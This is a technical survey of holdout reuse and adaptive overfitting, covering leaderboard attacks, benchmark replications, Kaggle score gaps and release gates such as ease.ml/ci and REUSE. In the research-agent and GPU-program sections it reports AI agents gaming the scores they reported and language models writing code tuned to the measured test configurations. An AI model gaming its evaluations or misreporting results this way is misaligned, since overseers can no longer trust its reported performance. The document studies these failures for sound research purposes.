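The proof uses a leaderboard to answer arbitrary adaptive questions. The analyst prepares a sequence of models in advance, each certain to lead under a known weighting. Before submitting each model, the analyst changes its losses slightly, which shifts its average loss in proportion to the unknown average. The model still leads, so the leaderboard must publish a score close to its true one. The analyst subtracts the known part to estimate the unknown average. If the leaderboard names only the winner, the analyst submits two models with the same losses, one shifted by the unknown average and the other by a chosen number.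 The winner shows which is larger, and repeating this with other numbers narrows down the average.

Allouah and Duchi also designed a mechanism, the Frontier Ladder, that comes close to this limit. It keeps a new model's losses only if they beat those already kept by a clear margin under some permitted weighting, and it adds noise to the comparison and to the losses it keeps. It has to check every permitted weighting, not just the one a user requested, because a model with losses of (1, 0) is useless to someone who cares only about the first criterion but may suit a later user who cares about the second. The guarantee contains an unspecified constant, so nobody can yet calculate how large a holdout a real leaderboard would need.

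Their router attacks test how much this matters on real benchmarks with five to ten criteria. They compared a single score, published only when it sets a record, with *Pareto feedback*, which reveals the task-by-task losses of any router that no earlier submission had beaten on every task. A false winner is a final router that ranks first against the genuine models on the reused examples but not on the held-out ones. The score gap is the largest difference between the best published loss and the best loss on the held-out examples during a run. The table gives its 90th percentile over 250 trials.

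| Benchmark | Submissions | Score gap, Pareto (points) | Score gap, single score (points) | False winners, Pareto | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | 8.4 | 4.1 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

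Pareto feedback was worse than single-score feedback on every benchmark, but the size of the difference varied a lot. On HELM Lite, the single score prevented nearly all false winners, while on LiveBench it prevented few. Single-score feedback in these tests protects less than the Ladder does, because it publishes every new record, however small the improvement. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell to 8.4% with a single score and 66.8% with Pareto feedback. Larger margins reduce the rate further, but they also hide real improvements.

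The attacker chose the two underlying models because they made different mistakes on separate calibration data, which is far from normal development. Allouah and Duchi suggest testing whether ordinary work has the same effect by tracing which comparisons guide later models and checking whether the gains persist on fresh examples.

### Populations close to a known distribution

The fingerprinting attack needs a population of secret examples hidden among an enormous number of possible ones. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) rules out such populations by assuming that the mechanism and the analyst can sample from a known distribution, the prior. The true population is *λ-dense* if no example is more than 1/λ times as probable in the population as under the prior. For instance, the inputs may come from a known simulation while an unknown rule assigns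 each input one of two labels. If the prior pairs the same inputs with coin-flip labels, every real example is twice as probable in the population as under the prior, so λ is one half.

The mechanism builds up a formula that predicts answers.

1. For each question, it predicts the answer from the formula, using samples from the prior.
2. If the prediction is close to the holdout average, it returns the prediction.
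3. If not, it returns the holdout average, rounded, and adds a small multiple of the question to the formula to correct it.

If the population is dense, the formula needs at most about 128/(λε²) corrections, however many questions the analyst asks. Here ε is the permitted error on a scale from −1 to 1. Only the positions and values of the corrections reveal anything new about the holdout, so the proof can count transcripts, as the SparseValidate proof does. The amount of data required grows with the logarithm of the number of questions, and the mechanism runs efficiently.

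The constants are again large. For a million accuracy questions, a margin of 5 points and λ of one half, the proof gives a sample size of roughly three billion. Gaussian noise would need about 40 million examples, if its margins scale as the theory predicts. The logarithmic growth becomes an advantage only with far more than a million questions. The assumption is also hard to meet outside simulations and designed experiments, since nobody has a sampler for all the photographs or prompts that a deployed system might receive. Huh points out that a public sample does not solve this, because it gives no information about examples that are not in it.

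### From the worst case to an ordinary developer

The limit of n² questions describes how the required data grow with the number of questions, not the point at which a real holdout stops working. With the constants that Steinke and Ullman use, their attack takes about 4 million times n² questions. For a holdout of 10,000 examples, that is 4 × 10¹⁴ questions, more than any team will ask. A developer who receives exact scores loses any useful guarantee after a few hundred questions, because the provable margins become too wide.

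The analyst in the hardness proofs also has an advantage that developers lack. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023), in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, object that this analyst chooses the population as well as the questions, and so knows secrets about it that the mechanism does not. However, Cohen and colleagues report that the limit of about n² remains when someone else chooses the population, so the hardness does not come only from the analyst's secret knowledge.

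These results show that no mechanism can guarantee accurate answers to unlimited adaptive questions from a fixed holdout for every population and analyst, though they don't imply that a given developer's scores are wrong. A supplier who offers unlimited testing on one holdout must be assuming something about the population or the analyst, or giving less than a full answer to each question, and a developer should find out which.

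The limits above assume independent examples, but many benchmarks contain several questions about the same document or several pictures from the same video. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) shows that when data are correlated in this way, under natural conditions, even a mechanism that adds noise can answer only about n adaptive questions. That is about as many as a deterministic mechanism can answer on independent examples when the analyst has unlimited computing power.

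## How much reused benchmarks have overfitted in practice

The attacks and hardness proofs show that an analyst could overfit a holdout. Measuring how much analysts have done so in practice requires examples that played no part in development. To get this evidence, researchers have rebuilt well-known test sets and studied the scores that competition organisers withheld until the end.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

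CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes. By 2019 researchers had tuned models on its holdout and on ImageNet's for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new holdouts of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10 they returned to the larger image collection that its creators had used, and two of them did the labelling that students had done for the original. For ImageNet they took pictures from the same photo site and a similar period, and paid crowd workers to pick out those that matched each class.

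They then ran models from a decade of research on the old and new images. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
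| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Chance in drawing the new images explains only about one point of the fall in accuracy. The rest must come from adaptivity, because developers had fitted their models to the old images, or from a difference between the old and new populations. Recht and colleagues separated these by comparing models of different ages. If tuning had inflated the old scores, later models, which had been through more of it, should have lost more accuracy, and the new scores should have levelled off. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old images went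 with 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, so more accurate models tended to lose less.

Part of this steepness comes from the scale. The best CIFAR-10 model lost 2.9 points, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the random-features model's error rate nearly doubled. Recht and colleagues also convert each accuracy into standard deviations of a bell curve. On that scale, all four CIFAR-10 models in the table lose between 0.45 and 0.47. Such similar losses could mean that the new images were somewhat harder for every model, or that adaptivity had inflated all the old scores equally. Recht and colleagues say they cannot exclude a roughly constant loss from adaptivity.

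The size of the fall depended heavily on which images were chosen. An image's *selection frequency* is the share of crowd workers who picked it as an example of its class. The average fall of 11.8 points on ImageNet was measured on a new test set that matched the selection frequencies of the original. On images that at least 70% of workers had picked, accuracy fell by 3.2 points, and on the most-picked images the models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original holdout. All three sets contained correctly labelled pictures from the same source.

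Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a bias in the matching. Selection frequencies measured with few workers are noisy, so some ambiguous pictures got a high frequency by luck and entered the new set as if they were clear. After new measurements and a correction, about 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Adaptivity can therefore explain at most a few points of the drop, and possibly none.

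### Public and private scores on Kaggle

A rebuilt test set always differs a little from the old one. Kaggle competitions mostly avoid this problem because the company randomly splits one set of examples into a public and a private part. Participants submit predictions for all the examples without knowing which part each belongs to. They see the public score during the competition and the private score only after the deadline.

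Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Of the 34 that used plain accuracy, 29 had an average difference within about two percentage points, and the public score was higher roughly as often as the private one. The other five all had defects. One did not split its data randomly, one took its roughly 4,000 examples from only seven people, and three had a public or private test set of 209 examples or fewer.

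In one of the largest competitions, participants made 24,532 submissions against 59,657 public examples. With that many submissions, the boosting attack on two-label examples could have produced a gap of about 20 points. The public scores of the top tenth of actual submissions were about one point too high.

There are still some signs of overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split would produce gaps as large as the observed ones. In most of the four largest competitions, large gaps were more common than random splits would produce, especially among the best submissions, where adaptive overfitting should be strongest. But with so many examples, even a tiny systematic gap is statistically significant, and the calculation doesn't account for similar models having similar gaps. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a holdout that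 has to withstand reuse.

On ImageNet, accuracy fell but the models kept their ranking. Accuracy mostly held on Kaggle, but rankings there can change a lot when many teams are within a fraction of a point of each other, even if nobody has overfitted. Roelofs and colleagues therefore left rank changes out of their study. A stable ranking is enough for a developer who only wants the better of two models, but anyone who quotes an error rate needs the accuracy to hold.

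Competition leaders do sometimes lose first place because of overfitting. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle competition on particle-physics data with close to 2,000 participants, in which the team that led the public ranking finished eighth. The team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise the public score. Its results had a sharp peak on the public data and no matching peak on the private data.

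### Why ordinary reuse has done little harm

Overfitting may have been limited because successful models have short descriptions and because researchers respond only to clear improvements, as the Ladder algorithm does. Allouah and Duchi showed that responding only to clear improvements gives less protection when a leaderboard has several criteria. Three other explanations concern the models, the task and the analyst.

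**Similar models make similar mistakes.** If two models get almost the same examples right and one scores too high on the holdout by luck, the other probably does too, so testing both adds little to the chance of a misleading score. The union bound ignores this overlap. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, against the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent.

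By the ordinary union bound, ImageNet's 50,000 images are enough to measure the accuracy of about 257,000 models of typical accuracy, all to within one percentage point of their population accuracy. Accounting for the similarity between pairs of models raises this number about fourfold. It rises to about 100 million if we also assume that all models classify the same easy images correctly and make independent mistakes on the rest. In an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10, the models agreed on 97.5% of images, and accounting for similarity alone raised the number of testable models about tenfold.

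These numbers apply to models fixed in advance. For an adaptive analyst, 18 yes/no answers can lead to roughly 257,000 different models. Four times as many models allow only two more answers, and 100 million models allow about 27 answers in total. Pairwise similarity on this scale cannot explain how a benchmark can return thousands of exact scores with little overfitting. Mania and colleagues also prove a stronger result for adaptive analysts, but it requires a small collection of models that resembles every model the analyst might have submitted. That is much harder to check than the similarity of 66 published models.

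**Many classes make attacks harder.** Feldman and colleagues showed that an attack needs more questions when there are more classes, and *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later settled how much overfitting an attack can cause. This should help protect ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. But the most effective attack that Feldman and colleagues tried on ImageNet started from a good existing model, which every serious developer has, and chose only among the few classes that model rated most likely for each picture. With two candidates per picture, the problem is nearly a two-class one. The number of classes also does little to explain the results on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, or in the 40 Kaggle competitions scored by AUC, a measure normally used for two-class problems.

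**Real analysts forget or anchor.** In *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019), each new answer updates the analyst's state of knowledge, and that state alone determines the next question. A *progressive* analyst gives less weight to older answers, because each update shrinks differences left over from earlier answers by a factor λ below 1. Such an analyst behaves almost like one who sees only the most recent answers. In the error bound, the total number of questions then matters only through its logarithm, multiplied by a factor proportional to

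K = log(1/(1 − λ)) / log(1/λ)

K is 1 for λ = 0.5, about 22 for λ = 0.9 and about 460 for λ = 0.99, so the protection weakens quickly as the analyst's memory improves. A *conservative* analyst anchors on early answers, so later answers change the analyst's state less and less. Zrnic and Hardt prove a similar guarantee for conservative analysts when the mechanism adds noise.

They motivate these definitions with known psychological biases and with algorithms such as gradient descent, so how fast working researchers forget remains an open question. Researchers in a field that publishes its results probably forget rather slowly, and an AI agent with a complete log need not forget at all. Recht and colleagues found little evidence in their data for one explanation over another, and Mania and colleagues expect that several contribute.

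### Hyperparameter searches and research agents

More recent work has looked at automated searches, which can use a holdout much more intensively than people do. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) re-analysed runs from seven earlier studies. In each run, a program tried many values for the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) and kept those with the best validation score. The researchers also had scores on separate test data.

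Schneider and colleagues call it *overtuning* when the current choice does worse on the test data than an earlier choice did. They measure it as a fraction of the largest improvement the search had achieved. If the test error starts at 20%, falls to 15% with an early choice and ends at 16%, the search has lost one of the five points it gained, so the relative overtuning is 0.2. A value above 1 means that the final choice does worse on the test data than the first one.

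About 60% of the runs had no overtuning, 70% had less than 0.1, and 10% had more than 1. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved the test score by less than 0.001, because the overtuning ratio is unstable when the improvement is that small. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others it occurred in more than half of the runs and was severe in more than 15%.

All of these runs used random search or a fixed grid, so no setting depended on an earlier score. The overtuning therefore comes from picking the best of many noisy scores, and adaptive searches could overtune more. Schneider and colleagues cite mixed evidence. Schröder and colleagues (2025) found that a search that learns from earlier scores produced a larger gap between validation and test scores than random search did, and that the gap grew with the number of trials. Fabris and Freitas (2019) found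 no significant link between the gap and the number of trials.

Research agents have a similar problem. In MLE-bench, AI agents enter past Kaggle competitions and can win medals. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Toledo and colleagues (2025), who selected each agent's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score. The share of runs that won a medal rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. A better selection method could not recover all of this gain, because choosing the highest test score also favours submissions that were lucky on the test set.

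Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the loss to agents that gamed the scores they reported for their own work, and to the use of one validation set for both the search and the final choice. Bugs and changing random splits add noise, which lets a weak solution win on a lucky split. Their system, AIRA2, uses one fixed split, hides the labels from the agents, calculates every score itself and reserves separate data for the final choice. Its mean percentile rank on the competition leaderboards rose from 81.5 after 24 hours to 83.1 after 72.

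They conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorised data, caused the earlier overfitting. Picking a solution because of a lucky score still produces a misleading result, but cleaner measurement can remove much of this error without limiting the number of experiments.

### GPU programs that recognised the test

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, studied a much harsher case. Three language models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, tried to speed up GPU programs on ten tasks from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography.

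1. The model reads the task description, the best program so far and the latest feedback, and writes a new version.
2. The test software runs it on a few *configurations*, typically three. These are settings such as the size of the problem or the modulus used in the arithmetic. The software reports the speed and correctness for each one.
3. The new version replaces the old one only if its combined score is higher. A wrong result on any configuration makes the score zero.
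4. After 10 to 15 rounds, the software runs the final program on a configuration that it never used in the search.

Nobody asked the models to exploit the scoring, and the task descriptions required code that works for any configuration. A search counted as a win if its final program was at least 5% faster than the starting one on the measured configurations. Of 53 wins, 16 (30%) did not generalise, because the program was wrong on the unseen configuration or less than 5% faster there. With so few wins, the uncertainty range is about 20% to 44%.

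| Why the win did not carry over | Wins | Example: speed on measured configurations | Speed on the unseen one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code tuned to the measured settings | 9 | 8.14 times the original | 0.90 times |
| Errors in code that the measured settings never ran | 2 | 36.5 times | wrong results |
| Method suited to the measured data or sizes | 3 | 6.87 times | 1.02 times |
| No room for improvement on the unseen setting | 2 | 1.26 times | 1.00 times |

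In the table's first row, Claude Opus wrote a fast path for polynomials of degree 2, which it called "the benchmark case" in its response. All the measured configurations had degree 2, and the unseen one had degree 3. The task description forbade hard-coding such values as constants. Claude Opus complied by having the program read the degree at run time and branch on it.

Other failures are harder to spot because a search of the code for suspicious branches would not find them. In one cryptographic task, Claude Opus rewrote a routine and made the program 2.1 times as fast on the measured configurations. The unseen configuration used the routine fifteen times per thread instead of three, which exhausted the processor's registers, and the program ran at a third of its original speed.

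The other 37 wins, or 70%, carried over. On one cryptographic task the models found speedups of 4.8 to 27 times that held after a change of number system. But four of the 37 are doubtful, because the task descriptions had accidentally disclosed the unseen configuration and the programs contained a branch for it. When Gallego repeated those tasks without the disclosure, the branches disappeared. Most of the programs still carried over, but one by GPT-5.5 that had run at 2.31 times the original speed on the unseen configuration fell to 0.68 times.

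Gallego also calculates what transcript counting would guarantee. Three speeds per round, each a 64-bit number, make 1,920 bits over ten rounds. With N configurations and 95% confidence, the margin as a multiple of the whole range of possible scores is

√((1,921·ln 2 + ln 20) / 2N)

For N = 3 the margin is 14.9 times the range, so the bound is meaningless. If the models had received only one yes/no answer per round, the margin would still be 1.33 times the range. Even a single program fixed in advance would have a margin of 0.71 times the range, so much of the problem is the small number of configurations. A margin of one tenth of the range would require about 530 configurations with yes/no answers and about 67,000 with full numerical feedback.

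The bound also assumes independent draws from one population, whereas Gallego chose the configurations by hand and deliberately made the unseen one different. The failures therefore combine overfitting with a change of population, as the accuracy drops on ImageNet may. In many cases, though, the code contains branches for the measured settings, which is direct evidence of overfitting. The programs can read which configuration they are running on, so this holdout was much more exposed than Kaggle's hidden labels.

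Gallego proves that this kind of recognition is enough for an attack using only yes/no comparisons. In a simulation with 48 configurations, six comparisons raised the measured score by about 14 points out of 100 with no real improvement. Branches written for particular configurations gain little when the test draws from a range too large to list. But a large range does not stop a program from exploiting the general shape of the measured data, as in the example that fell from 6.87 to 1.02 times the original speed. Two programs failed the unseen test only because its sizes, 192 and 1,536, were not powers of two.

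The study is small, with one search per model and task on a single Apple chip. Gallego repeated three of the searches. One failed again through a different shortcut, one genuinely succeeded again, and the third did not reproduce its earlier win. A language model classified the causes of failure, and a second model that did not see its answers agreed on 15 of 21 cases.

### How far the reassuring results extend

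On image benchmarks and in Kaggle competitions, ordinary development against thousands of examples with hidden labels has often caused little overfitting, and models that did better on the old data have usually done better on new data too. This evidence is limited to famous public benchmarks, and similar studies of companies' internal test sets would be harder to do.

There is less reason for confidence when optimisation is strong and uses detailed feedback on a few visible cases. Gallego's searches differ from Kaggle in the number of examples, the detail of the feedback, the visibility of the settings and the kind of analyst, so we cannot tell from this comparison which difference matters most. Using AI agents does not by itself explain the failures, since the agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* overfitted little when they received only one-bit feedback.

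## Release rules that reuse one holdout

In continuous integration, software teams run an automatic test on every change to their code and merge only the changes that pass. A team can do the same with a machine-learning model by testing each new version on one holdout. If the developers learn only whether each version passed, the number of possible transcripts stays small, and the team can use the description-length theorem to set a release rule. The team fixes the total probability of a wrong acceptance and divides it among all possible histories of passes and failures. It accepts an update only when the evidence is strong enough to keep the probability of wrongly accepting it within that update's share.

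### ease.ml/ci

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, describe what they believe to be the first continuous-integration system for machine learning. The people responsible for the test specify a condition, for example that the new model must be at least two percentage points more accurate than the old one, along with a tolerance ε, a failure probability δ and the number H of models they expect to test. The system calculates how many examples they must supply and then reports whether each submitted model passes. After H submissions it requires a new holdout, and the developers may use the old one for tuning.

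For a condition on the accuracy of a single model, the holdout needs

n = (H·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2ε²

examples. H submissions have 2ᴴ possible histories of passes and failures, each history receives a failure probability of δ/2ᴴ, and this adds H·ln 2 to the numerator.

Renggli and colleagues give the example of testing whether accuracy exceeds 80%, with a tolerance of 5 points, 32 models and a failure probability of one in 10,000. The formula gives 6,279 examples. If the developer saw no results, 2,536 would be enough, while a fresh holdout for every model would take about 81,000 in total. With a tolerance of one point, the adaptive test needs about 157,000. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels for 32 models practical, because two to four engineers can label that many in a day at two seconds each.

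Comparing a new model with an old one takes more data, because the basic method estimates both accuracies separately. With a tolerance of one percentage point, it needs about 642,000 examples. But successive versions of a model usually agree on most examples. If they differ on at most 10%, a sharper inequality cuts the number to about 67,000. Only examples on which the two models disagree can affect the comparison, so the team can leave the others unlabelled. Renggli and colleagues estimate 2,188 labels per submission, but their formula covers a single test. Allowing for 32 adaptive tests raises the figure to about 6,800.

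A hybrid mode avoids needing most of the extra holdout data that adaptivity requires by replacing the holdout after the first submission passes. Until then the developer has heard only "fail", so each round has only one possible history, and the holdout can be as small as in the non-adaptive case. This is SparseValidate limited to one "yes". The mode suits release conditions that few submissions meet, such as a gain of ten points.

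The fully adaptive mode has two weaknesses. The team must choose H beforehand, and every history receives the same share, even though about 600 million histories have 16 passes out of 32 and only one has none. A more careful division gives larger shares to histories with few passes.

### The REUSE rule

Sun and colleagues divide the error this way in REUSE, a rule for self-improving AI agents. In each round a proposer, usually a language model, suggests K modifications of the current system. The rule either promotes one of them to be the new current system or keeps the existing one. With probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a real improvement on the population.

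The guarantee assumes, as described earlier, that the holdout is initially independent of everything that shapes the search and afterwards affects the search only through the decisions. The proposer therefore learns which candidate won, if any, but sees no scores or per-task results from the holdout. It can use development data without restriction.

For tasks that a system either passes or fails, REUSE compares each candidate with the current system by a paired sign test.

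1. Run both systems on every holdout task and keep only the M tasks on which exactly one of them succeeds.
2. Count the candidate's wins among these tasks. If the candidate is no better than the current system, each of the M tasks is a win with probability at most one half.
3. Calculate the chance that M fair coin flips would produce at least this many heads.
4. Let the candidate pass if this chance is at most half of the error share for the current round. The other half pays for a lower limit on the size of the gain.
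5. If several candidates pass, promote the one with the largest measured gain.

In round t, after p earlier promotions, the error share of each comparison is

δ(t, p) = α / [t(t+1) · (p+1)(p+2) · C(t−1, p) · Kᵖ⁺¹]

C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds ended in a promotion. Each of those p promotions could have picked any of K candidates, and there are K more to test now, which explains the power of K. The terms t(t+1) and (p+1)(p+2) divide the error among all possible rounds and promotion counts. The fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on never add up to more than 1, so the number of rounds doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

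The proof is a union bound over histories, along the lines of the proof for transcripts.

1. Any hypothetical history, such as promotions in rounds 4, 11 and 30, determines the current system and the next K candidates without consulting the holdout. The sign test for each candidate is therefore valid, and it errs with probability at most δ(t, p).
2. For round t and p promotions there are C(t−1, p)·Kᵖ histories with K comparisons each. Their error shares add up to α/[t(t+1)(p+1)(p+2)].
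3. Adding these totals over all p and all t gives at most α, so with probability at least 1 − α all promotions in the real run are correct.

Step 1 does not condition on a particular history, because doing so would change the distribution of the holdout and the sign test would no longer be valid.

### Round 50 after three promotions

Suppose the total error is 5%, the holdout has 10,000 tasks, there is one candidate per round, and the candidate and the current system differ on 10% of tasks. In round 50, after three promotions, there are C(49, 3) = 18,424 possible histories. The error share is

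δ = 0.05 / (2,550 × 20 × 18,424) ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹¹

Sun and colleagues show that the smallest gain the rule can reliably detect is about

√(2d·ln(2/δ) / n)

where d is the share of tasks on which the two systems differ. Here it is about 2.2 points. For a single test planned in advance at 5%, the same formula gives about 0.9 points.

The two systems differ on about 1,000 tasks, and the candidate has to win 604 of them. In a single planned test it would have to win 532, a measured gain of only 0.64 points, so the formula is somewhat pessimistic for lenient tests. A candidate whose true gain is at the threshold passes about half the time.

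The logarithm in the formula is 24.3, of which the count of histories contributes 9.8. Without that term the threshold would be 1.7 points instead of 2.2, so accounting for leakage through decisions adds about half a point. The table gives the threshold at other stages of the same run.

| Round | Earlier promotions | Smallest detectable gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 0 | 1.6 |
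| 50 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 10 | 3.4 |

If the team used the same paired test but gave every pass/fail history an equal share of the allowed error probability, as ease.ml/ci does, the threshold would be 2.8 points throughout a planned run of 50 rounds and 5.3 points throughout a planned run of 200. By round 50, REUSE is more lenient unless ten or more promotions have already occurred.

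Sun and colleagues also prove that this growing strictness is largely unavoidable for rules that compare a standardised gain with a threshold. Their proof uses promotions to carry out a boosting attack. The proposer adds to each candidate a random change that gives no gain in the population and, where necessary, a tiny real improvement. The gate promotes the candidates whose random changes happen to score well on the holdout. The proposer then submits a candidate that combines all the promoted random changes. This candidate has no real gain, but it passes unless the threshold has risen fast enough with the number of promotions. The attack uses graded scores, so it does not strictly cover the pass/fail version of REUSE.

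### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues tested the rule on Covertype, a public data set of forest records, where the task was to distinguish one type of tree cover from six others. The proposer was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model. In each of 200 rounds, it suggested up to eight changes to a classification program, such as a different learning rate or set of input variables. The researchers ran each rule 30 times, with a new random holdout each time, and measured true gains on 50,000 examples that no rule used. They counted a promotion as false if its gain on those examples was zero or less.

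| Rule | False promotions / all, 2,000 tasks | Final gain (points) | False promotions / all, 10,000 tasks | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the best scorer | 75 / 390 | 7.04 | 71 / 426 | 7.19 |
| Test each candidate at 5% | 4 / 193 | 6.45 | 3 / 243 | 7.23 |
| Split 5% equally over 1,600 comparisons | 0 / 38 | 2.35 | 0 / 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 / 97 | 7.02 | 0 / 177 | 7.19 |

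With a holdout of 2,000 tasks, picking the best scorer led to 75 false promotions and REUSE led to none, with almost the same final gain. But the runs differed in more than the promotion rule. REUSE tested a draft on the holdout only after the draft had clearly beaten the current system on 20,000 development examples. In a follow-up of ten new runs with the same settings, REUSE used the holdout only about four times per run. The development data therefore did most of the filtering, and the holdout check had few chances to produce a false promotion.

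The equal final gain also depends on a few runs. Four of the 30 REUSE runs with 2,000 tasks gained 9.7 to 10.8 points, while the other 26 averaged about 6.5. No run of any other rule gained more than 7.44. The different search procedure may explain those four high gains better than the test does.

Two further experiments examine the gate more directly. In the first, the proposer's best candidate went to the holdout in every round. The rule made no false promotions, but it made only 30 promotions in 30 runs with 2,000 tasks, and 100 with 10,000. The second cut the development set to 500 examples and lowered the threshold for submission, so that more poor candidates reached the holdout of 10,000. REUSE rejected all 9 candidates that had no real gain and made 47 correct promotions. Without the test, promoting every submission produced 6 false promotions, the worst of which lost 0.56 points.

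REUSE also reports how much total improvement it can guarantee. With 2,000 tasks, the lower limits for all promotions added up to a certified gain of 0.9 points on average, against a measured gain of 7.0. A direct comparison of the final system with the starting one, with its own 5% error allowance, certified 3.1 points. With 10,000 tasks, the two methods certified 2.7 and 5.3 points, against a measured gain of 7.2. Neither method certified more than the measured gain in any of the 60 runs.

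The experiment used one data set and one small proposer, and there were several points of accuracy to gain. The proof holds for any proposer that meets the two assumptions, but how useful the rule is depends on the size of the improvements still available. At these holdout sizes, REUSE would reject nearly all updates from a team whose updates typically gain half a point of accuracy.

### Whether earlier rules ignored leakage through decisions

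Sun and colleagues motivate REUSE by saying that recent methods either treat candidates as independent of the holdout or restrict feedback without accounting for what the decisions reveal. They wrongly include *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* in this criticism. That paper's one-bit bound counts the ways the improvements could fall among 50 submissions. For the fourth improvement, the count is C(49, 3) = 18,424, the same as REUSE's in round 50 after three promotions. SparseValidate counted pass/fail histories in 2015, and ease.ml/ci, which Sun and colleagues do not cite, did so in 2019.

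REUSE can detect smaller differences between records than the one-bit bound can. The one-bit bound puts a margin around each record score, and a reader can conclude that one record beats another only if their intervals do not overlap. With 10,000 tasks, the margins for the third and fourth records are 2.5 and 2.8 points, so their scores must differ by more than 5 points. The paired test needs a difference of 2.2 points at 10% disagreement. REUSE also allows several candidates per round and needs no preset limit on rounds or promotions.

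### Other gates and what they assume

Four other proposals handle the reuse of evaluation data differently. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the chance of any bad acceptance but needs fresh evidence for each test. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) limits the error of each candidate separately. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) limits the proportion of bad acceptances with a method called TRUST. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) restricts the set of models that the search can reach.

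| Gate | What it limits | What it assumes about reuse |
|---|---|---|
| ease.ml/ci | The chance of any wrong pass in H planned tests | Developers learn only pass or fail |
| REUSE | The chance of any false promotion, in a run of any length | The proposer learns only the promotion decisions |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | The chance of any false acceptance, in a run of any length | Each test uses evidence that is fresh for its candidate |
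| PACE | The chance of a false acceptance for each candidate | Reuse does not bias the comparison |
| TRUST | The expected share of accepted updates that lose more than a tolerance | Reuse bias stays below a limit that the user chooses |
| Capacity gate | The chance of any accepted update that fails to lower the population risk | All reachable models belong to a limited family fixed in advance |

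**Fresh evidence.** A Gödel machine, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test. The k-th test may have an error probability of at most α/[k(k+1)], so a union bound limits the probability of any error across all tests to α. The formula doesn't count possible histories because the evidence in each test must be valid however the agent chose the candidate. New examples from the population meet this requirement.

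The requirement is easy to weaken by accident. In their learning experiment, Wu and colleagues drew 25,000 random examples for each test from the same pool of 49,968 images. Because each draw was new, the tests were valid for accuracy on the pool. A model that had overfitted the pool would also pass them, so they limit their claim to the pool. In two attempts, the gate accepted a model that gained 11.9 points and rejected one that gained 0.4 points on development data and nothing in the test.

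PACE treats the comparison between a candidate and the current system as a series of bets. The gate starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes half its current wealth on each task where exactly one of the two systems succeeds. If the candidate wins, wealth grows by half, and if it loses, wealth halves. The gate accepts the candidate once wealth reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If a candidate is no better than the current system, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the gate has at most a 5% chance of ever accepting it. The gate can therefore check the results after every task and stop as soon as wealth reaches 20.

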